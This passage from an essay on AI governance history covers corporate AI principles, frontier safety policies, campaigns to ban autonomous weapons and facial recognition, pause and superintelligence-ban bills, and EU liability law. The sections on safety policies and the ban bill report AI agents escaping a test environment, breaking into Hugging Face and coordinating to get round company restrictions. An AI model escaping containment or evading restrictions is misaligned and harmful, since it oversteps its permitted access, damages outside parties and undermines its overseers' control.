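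Seven of the principles were aims, such as avoiding unfair bias. Pichai also listed four kinds of AI that Google would not build, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms". Outsiders could check whether Google kept at least the promise about weapons, which they couldn't do for most principles. Google could still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and much else.

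Google deleted the list, including its pledge on weapons and surveillance, in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out any product. Google had made the original pledge under pressure from staff, and that pressure had since weakened. In 2024 the company dismissed dozens of employees over sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

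### The OpenAI Charter

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the more unusual promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

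Stopping competition with a rival to help it would have been a large sacrifice, but OpenAI alone would decide whether the rival's values were sound, whether its safety work was good enough and how close it was to AGI. A company that wanted to keep competing could find fault with any rival. The promise also works best with one clear leader, because if three laboratories were equally close, it would not be obvious which of them OpenAI should help.

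The attorneys general preserved the Charter in 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California's agreement requires the company to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this but pointed out that the company's certificate of incorporation omitted the promise to stop and assist, and concluded that the promise did not legally bind the company. An attorney general could perhaps still enforce it through the agreements, but none has tried.

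OpenAI's leaders have since stopped mentioning the promise. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not offer to step aside for anyone. Desmarais (2026) noted the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. The promise has not been tested, but the Charter that contains it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it still stood by the promise and explain how it would keep it.

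### Withholding dangerous work

OpenAI also predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. Two months earlier, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 26 researchers from OpenAI, Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere had given reasons for doing so. They urged AI researchers to learn from computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw usually tells the software's maker before telling the public. They suggested exploring risk assessments before publication, sharing some results only with trusted groups, and letting people use a system through a central service without giving them a copy.

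In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in convincing English, because it was worried about fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing, so the delay had not kept the technology from people with modest funds.

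There is good evidence that the GPT-2 announcement drew on the report and the Charter. Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Dario Amodei worked on both the report and the announcement, which quoted the Charter's prediction. Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced in retrospect, but he credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each one.

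The practice has since changed from delaying publication to controlling access. Several leading companies now keep their best models on their own computers and let customers use them online, which also protects their income. They restrict access to the most dangerous abilities further. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking, and OpenAI planned to open the advanced hacking abilities of its Astra model to a small group of testers first. Some companies do not follow this norm and publish their models for anyone to download, after which they cannot recall the copies.

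### Frontier safety policies

Conditional promises like the Charter's returned in 2023, this time tied to what a company's own models could do. Anthropic published the first of these frontier safety policies that September. It defined "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stronger protection against misuse and theft. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company cannot add the required safeguards in time.

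OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with a similar policy in May 2024. That month, 16 companies meeting in Seoul promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

These policies changed some behaviour. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with prompting it to build programs, switched on in May 2025, that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company's own reviewers also found small breaches of the policy. In 2024, according to Anthropic (2026), one round of tests finished three days late and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the breaches posed minimal risk.

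Anthropic dropped the promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it gave three main reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer prove that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that it was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, later levels would need some safeguards that no single company could provide. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

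The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises, in two situations that depend on its competitors, to delay its most capable models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

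| Situation | OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Anthropic's policy (2023) | Anthropic's policy (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has a clear lead | No promise to slow down | Pause if its safeguards fall behind | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All close rivals are careful | Stop and assist one that is near AGI first | Pause if its safeguards fall behind | Delay until its protection matches theirs |
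| A careless rival is close | No promise to slow down | Pause if its safeguards fall behind | No promise to delay, but it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Only the 2023 policy covered the case in the last row, a close race with a careless rival, which is also when a pause would hurt a company most. That promise was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite by someone at Anthropic, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might if competitors made no similar commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred that it do so openly rather than quietly break them. The new policy does add some outside scrutiny by requiring Anthropic to publish a report on its models'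 risks every three to six months and, in some cases, to have independent experts review it in public.

OpenAI retained a promise to halt development, although it too made an allowance for rivals. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" level of ability needs strong safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for such a model. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI warned that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

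That rule was first tested in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that models in a hacking test had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The company paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

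A leading company had thus slowed down at some disadvantage to itself. It is hard to say how much of this the framework caused, because OpenAI was also reacting to the break-in. Nor did OpenAI clearly follow the framework's wording. Before August it had specified no safeguards for a Critical model, so a strict reading would have required it to stop all development of Astra until it had. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could answer that it had specified them by the time it confirmed the model's level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was by then rewriting the framework.

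Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have taken up part of the idea and begun to require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped to inform these rules. But if a company can face a penalty for breaking its published plan, it has a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to comply with the Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain found that the document lacked the promise to stop development at the Critical level.

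### Whether principles change decisions

In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich compared 84 documents setting out principles for AI in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. The documents used many of the same words but disagreed about what they meant, why they mattered and who should act on them. These counts do not measure whether the principles changed anyone's behavior.

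In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University tested whether seeing a code of ethics affects people's decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to read 11 short stories about dilemmas at work and choose what to do. Only some of the participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists. The researchers found no evidence that seeing the code changed the answers.

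The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Suppose half of the 168 participants saw the code, and about half of the others gave the ethical answer to a yes-or-no question. If the code raised that share by ten percentage points, a standard test on one story would miss the difference about three times in four. Participants also read the code only once and faced no consequences for ignoring it, whereas a company can train and discipline its staff. The result is mainly evidence against the hope that publishing a code is enough. Google's experience is consistent with that, since its pledge on weapons followed a revolt by staff who were ready to resign.

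The best case for principles is that they give governments a text to agree on. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI after consulting a group of more than 50 experts from governments, business, universities and trade unions. It contains five principles for those who build or use AI:

- benefit to people and the planet
- human rights and fairness
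- transparency
- safety and security
- accountability.

The OECD's AI principles overlap heavily with the ideas that Jobin and her colleagues counted. Forty-two countries signed up at the outset, and a month later the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD text. In *AI Policies Redux*, on BLOG@CACM, Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, describes the OECD principles as the first AI principles that national governments endorsed. The OECD updated them in 2024.

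The OECD's recommendation is not legally binding, but officials have reused its language. The EU's AI Act, which also drew on ethics guidelines from the EU's own experts, defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD's revised text. This similarity is good evidence that the definition came from the OECD, but only the definition, since legislators had to supply the Act's duties and fines.

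## 2015–2026: calls to ban or pause AI

While companies promised to restrain themselves, others wanted governments to ban some kinds of AI. In 2015 the most prominent campaign was to ban weapons that choose their own targets. Few people wanted to halt AI research in general, and much of the discussion of that idea was about why it would fail. By September 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed a law to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence permanently.

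### How researchers saw a halt in 2014

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reviewed researchers' proposals for dealing with the risks of AGI. The proposals included giving up AGI research altogether, but Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider this one of the most promising.

Some of the proposals would have allowed narrower bans. Yampolskiy wanted review boards for AI projects, like those universities already use for experiments on people, that could forbid work on AGI. Richard Posner, a US judge, suggested a federal board that could stop any research posing an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson, a lawyer, had the most detailed plan. He proposed a treaty under which experts would decide whether a technology gave "reasonable" cause for concern. If they agreed it did, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it.

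The survey also listed reasons to expect a ban to fail. Nobody had found a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI, so a ban would be hard to write. AGI might give a decisive advantage to the first country that built it, and a country could probably develop it in secret more easily than nuclear weapons. Limits in one country might therefore make others work faster. The economist James Miller thought most nations would eventually break a treaty.

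Sotala and Yampolskiy were less pessimistic. They pointed out that the most advanced research tends to need large investments, which other governments might detect without mass surveillance. They also thought an arms race over AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes, so they supported regulation in general but admitted they did not know which kind would work.

### The recombinant DNA precedent

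Advocates of a halt to AI could point to an earlier research pause that had worked. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

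The halt lasted about seven months. At the Asilomar meeting of February 1975, some 150 people decided that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the halt. It covered a few experiments that only a small number of laboratories could do, and the leading scientists who asked for it were giving up their own work. Most of them depended on public money, so a funding agency could enforce the rules that followed. There was also little profit to lose, since Genentech, the first big company in the field, was not founded until 1976.

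Few of these conditions apply to AI. Berg wrote in 2008 that it is too late for this kind of agreement once company scientists dominate a field. AI research was already moving into large companies when the first campaigns for a ban began.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A drone that a pilot steers by remote control could become one with different software.

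In July 2015 FLI published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Musk, Hassabis and the physicist Stephen Hawking also signed it. The signatories expected an arms race if any major power developed such weapons. They argued that autonomous weapons would become cheap because they need no rare materials, and that terrorists and dictators would eventually get them. As precedents, they cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons and a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers.

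The laser ban was a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and campaigners hoped to add another. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had been calling for a ban since 2013, and members of the convention began informal talks in 2014. A formal group of government experts first met in November 2017. By then, 22 countries wanted an outright ban, according to IndustryWeek's *Calls Mount for Action on ‘Killer Robots’ After UN Talks* (2017).

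The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing Politico, reported in 2018 that the United States and Russia were among a few countries that had blocked a move towards treaty talks. At the convention's review conference in 2021, the members agreed only to continue discussions. Fortune (2021) reported that the United Kingdom, India and Israel had joined the United States and Russia in opposing binding limits there.

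Countries that wanted a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. According to a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2024), 164 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. That was the vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee, where five states voted against. The committee passed further resolutions by 161 votes to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025, when the United States switched from yes to no. For 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots put the number of supporters at 163 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These figures overstate support for a ban, because the resolutions asked for reports and consultations, which a state could support while opposing a treaty.

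### The review conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Red Cross wanted binding rules by 2026 and saw the convention's next review conference as the best chance of getting them. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed in September on a text defining the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states that favoured moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention.

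Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome. A clear majority had backed the proposal early in the week. By Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and then for an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states were still considering whether to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

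The expert group has until 2028 to write a text, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing laws of war already covered the weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also listed Israel among the opponents.

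Most governments supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 such states, Jurist reported. Even if a few of them were outside the convention, the rest would probably have had the 86 votes needed for a two-thirds majority of its 128 members. Under the consensus rule, they got neither a treaty nor a promise to negotiate one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", and a diplomat told Reuters that a protocol was still possible. The proposed ban is still pending, but any member will again be able to block it in 2028.

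Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left it because they feared a Russian attack. If the main military powers refused to join a ban on autonomous weapons, it might still discourage some companies and armies, but it would not bind the countries best able to build such weapons.

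The best argument against a ban is that autonomous weapons might spare civilians by hitting their targets more precisely. The United States has made this argument (Cyprus Mail, 2021). It addresses the objection that the machines make mistakes, but not the fear of the 2015 letter's signatories that anyone could use such weapons cheaply, because a more accurate weapon would also be a better tool for an assassin.

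A ban would also be hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval. Armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, but the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists' claims that some forces had already used drones that strike independently, although these were not yet widespread.

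### Facial recognition

Campaigners made faster progress against facial recognition. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of three commercial programs that judged a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and up to 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. That July the American Civil Liberties Union called on Congress to halt police use of facial recognition, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the government to regulate the technology.

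Congress passed neither a moratorium on facial recognition nor a general law governing it, but some cities restricted its use. San Francisco barred its own departments, including the police, from using it in May 2019. More than a dozen other cities followed, including Oakland and Boston. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to US police.

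Some of the limits on facial recognition did not last. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020 but in 2022 let the police use the technology to investigate violent crimes. Virginia stopped local police from using it without the legislature's approval, then gave them general permission, with conditions, a year later. California let a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire. Police also found ways round the rules. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

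A city can restrict facial recognition more easily than a group of states can agree to restrict weapons. It can stop its own police from buying the technology without anyone else's agreement, it can check the purchase records, and it does not fall behind a rival by going without. But a council can also change its mind on its own, as New Orleans did when worries about crime grew. Campaigners had wanted a national halt but got scattered local bans. The EU later restricted live facial recognition by police in its AI Act.

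### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, had suggested that governments would not regulate AGI until an "AGI Sputnik" made the possibility obvious, and that there might then be too little time to negotiate a treaty. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had that effect to some extent. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published a letter calling on all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Under the proposal, the laboratories would use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check, and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to stop. The signatories included Musk and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

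No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so the company may have unintentionally done part of what the letter asked. Musk launched a competing company, xAI, that year. The request was also hard to apply because there was no agreed measure of how powerful GPT-4 was. Even if the laboratories had paused, they could have resumed after six months with nothing settled.

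FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, replaced the time limit with conditions. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. They included Bengio, Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. They did not ask companies to stop working on less capable AI. The first condition would be difficult to meet, because researchers would have to use tests on weaker systems to judge the safety of one that nobody was allowed to build.

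In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

| Proposal | What would stop | When it could restart |
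|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Developing superintelligence | After scientific agreement on safety and strong public support |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (2026) | Building new data centres | After Congress passes a law to protect the public |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Developing superintelligence, and advanced AI development in general | Superintelligence: never. Other advanced AI: once a new agency has rules and a review process |

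Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would give the new agency a seat in the cabinet and require it to monitor the most capable models throughout their life cycles. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

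The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than the name implies. It covers any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, whereas the 2025 statement was about machines that outperform all people at nearly everything. Current models already do so many kinds of mental work well that a court might find some of them illegal under the bill, and the magazine Reason attacked it on these grounds.

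The sponsors' main evidence was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Senator Bernie Sanders' office said in its press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had coordinated to get round the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is good evidence that a leading company could temporarily lose control of its systems. But the office went too far in claiming that no company had taken meaningful steps to keep its promises to stop, because OpenAI had paused some of its training in August.

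### The arguments over a general halt

Supporters of a halt say governments could verify it because training the largest models takes a great deal of equipment. For example, countries might agree to ban training runs of more than 10^26 calculations. An H100, a common AI chip in 2023, can do about 10^15 calculations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. A run at the limit would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 32,000 chips working for three months. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Very few companies make such chips, and a building that uses so much power is hard to hide.

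The same limit would become less effective each year. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, after three years a developer could train an equally capable model on about 1,200 chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and would soon be inspecting many ordinary data centres. They would also need to monitor the research that produces the better methods, much of which is done on a smaller scale. A short halt to the largest projects therefore looks feasible to verify, but a permanent ban looks much harder.

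Opponents' strongest argument is that if the United States paused alone, Chinese laboratories could catch up and then overtake it, and American officials would have less influence over how anyone built the most capable systems. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the US pause would not depend on other countries joining.

Some company leaders say they would stop if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted Hassabis and Amodei. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and in February Amodei favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. If they meant it, the main obstacle is trust, which inspections could help provide. If either government would rather win the race than see everyone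 stop, better inspections would not be enough. Supporters of a ban reply that a country gains nothing by being the first to build a machine it cannot control.

That reply depends on the risk being irreversible. People can still adopt a useful technology after a delay, but they cannot recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control, so even a small reduction in such a risk could justify a harmful delay. Suppose AI would save five million lives a year, a one-year pause would postpone all of that, and a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. The pause would then be expected to save more lives than were lost to the delay if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 1,600.

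The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out future generations, though counting them would strengthen the case for delay. The calculation's weak point is the assumption that a pause lowers the risk. If only the most careful developers stopped, a pause might raise the risk, and in that case a larger catastrophe would be a stronger reason to continue development. The two sides can therefore agree about how bad the worst outcome would be and still disagree about a halt, because they have different expectations of what China and noncompliant companies would do.

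### A narrower ban

Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban. In November 2026, according to Reason, he said that the next Congress should ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better ones. The fear is that the systems could improve faster than people could test them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a similar warning when he called for an international agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact. Altman had suggested a milder measure in 2015, which was to approve each round of improvement by hand.

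A narrower ban would leave companies free to sell and improve most of their products, so it might attract more votes. But programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so Congress would have to decide how much of the work an AI system may do before the result counts as self-improvement. An inspector would need access to a company's internal records to check whether it had exceeded that limit. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills it has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

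## 2016–2026: rules for automated decisions, robots and liability

For ordinary automated systems, such as lawnmowers that steer themselves and programs that sort job applications, lawmakers asked who should pay when one causes harm and what its makers and users should have to tell the public. Hardly anyone wanted to ban such systems. The European Parliament started with liability in 2016, when its legal affairs committee drafted a report on robots.

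### What the European Parliament asked for

Parliament adopted the report in February 2017 by more than three votes to one. It cannot propose EU laws itself, so it asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose one. The Commission could refuse, according to EU Reporter, but had to give reasons. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) contained five main requests:

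- an EU agency for robotics and AI, which would supply expertise to governments, monitor the use of robots and recommend rules
- an EU register of advanced robots
- compulsory insurance, which makers or owners would buy much as car owners do
- a fund to compensate people whom an uninsured robot had harmed
- a study of whether the most sophisticated robots should eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause.

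Much of this was tentative. Parliament asked the Commission only to "consider" an agency, which would have given advice, like Calo's robotics commission, but would not have approved products. Each robot's registration number would link the register to the fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had paid into the fund and how much it would pay for damaged property. A maker or owner who contributed might get limited liability in return.

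Parliament's definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so the register would have excluded software with no body, such as a program that scores loan applicants.

The Commission never proposed the robot law. The EU's AI Act later created a register of high-risk AI systems and an AI Office within the Commission. No EU law requires the owners of robots or AI systems in general to buy insurance.

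### Electronic personality

A legal person is anyone or anything that can have legal rights and duties. A company is one, so it can own property and be sued separately from its shareholders. Parliament shared Scherer's fear that if a robot learned from experience and did something unforeseeable, the victim would have nobody to sue. If the robot were a legal person, the victim could sue it. Parliament raised this only as a long-term possibility, and it stated in the same resolution that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human.

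The idea still caused an outcry. In March 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter to the Commission opposing it, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, reported that more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed the letter by mid-April. The signatories called the proposal "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and blamed science fiction for distorting how people saw robots.

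The signatories, who numbered 220 by the time UP Magazine published *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, rejected three models for a robot's legal status. A status like a human being's would give robots human rights, such as the right to dignity or to pay. A company's status assumes that people direct the company. A trust, in which one person manages property for another, would also ultimately need a human trustee.

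The argument about human rights was weak, because a legal person need not have all the rights of a human being. The Commission's own Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies accepted that a robot's legal personality could in theory consist only of duties. But its *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) gave a better reason to reject legal personality for robots: a defendant needs money to pay damages. Suppose a delivery robot with €50,000 of its own injures a pedestrian, whose losses come to €300,000. If the pedestrian can sue only the robot, €250,000 goes unpaid, while the company that profits from the deliveries owes nothing. If somebody has to give the robot enough money or insurance to pay in full, the pedestrian is no better off than if the company had been liable.

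The experts also thought that people or companies were responsible for the risk in nearly every case, even when a machine was fully autonomous. Where existing law left a gap, they preferred to give people new duties rather than make machines legal persons. Some scholars thought they went too far. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a critical assessment of their report, objected to their "radical exclusion of electronic personhood".

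The European Parliament then dropped its own idea of electronic personality. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which passed by 626 votes to 25, states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". No EU institution has revived the proposal, so it counts as abandoned. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 went further and passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

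### Two directives on liability

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for whoever operates a high-risk AI system, with compulsory insurance. The European Commission chose a milder approach and in September 2022 proposed two directives, which are EU laws that each member state must write into its own law. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sued over somebody's carelessness. The other proposal was an update of the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. The Commission left strict liability for operators, and insurance, to a review five years after the AI Liability Directive was to take effect.

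If a robot lawnmower injures a neighbour shortly after a software update, ordinary negligence law usually requires the neighbour to prove that the maker was careless, that the carelessness made the mower go wrong, and that the mower caused the injury. The second point can be very hard to prove, because even the maker may be unable to explain why the software steered as it did.

The AI Liability Directive would have made that part of the case easier. The neighbour would still have had to prove that the maker broke a duty meant to prevent such injuries, such as a duty to test updates, and that the mower's behaviour caused the injury. The neighbour would also have had to show that the breach was "reasonably likely" to have influenced that behaviour. The court would then have presumed that it did, unless the maker proved otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, the court would have presumed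 this only if it found the link excessively difficult to prove. A missing form would not have been enough, because it would not have affected how the mower behaved.

The directive would also have helped victims get evidence about high-risk systems. A court could have ordered a company to hand over records even before anyone sued. If the company disobeyed such an order during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty at issue.

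Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the neighbour must prove that the mower was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. A mower that drives over someone's foot might well meet the last test. In technically complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its link to the harm need only show that it is likely. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions.

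| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the victim could sue | Anyone at fault, including a business that used the AI | The manufacturer, and in some cases importers, distributors and others in the supply chain |
| Carelessness | Victim had to prove a breach of duty, unless the defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence | Irrelevant |
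| Defect | Irrelevant | Victim must prove it, unless the court presumes it |
| Cause | Court could presume that the breach affected the AI's output; victim had to prove that the output caused the harm | Victim must prove that the defect caused the harm, unless the court presumes it |
| Harm covered | Whatever national law compensates | Death, injury (including psychological injury), and damage to private property or data |

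The new product rules cover software, including AI, and hold makers responsible for faulty updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates. Companies cannot use the kind of "hold harmless" clause that Shneiderman opposed to escape liability to an injured person. But a maker can usually avoid paying if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Parliament had worried about this kind of unforeseeable behaviour in 2017, and the expert group had advised against allowing the defence.

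The larger gap is in which harms the product rules cover. If a hiring program rejects a woman because of her sex, she has no claim under those rules because the rejection causes no injury or property damage. The AI Liability Directive could have helped her sue the employer or the program's maker where national law allowed such a claim.

### The withdrawal and the start date

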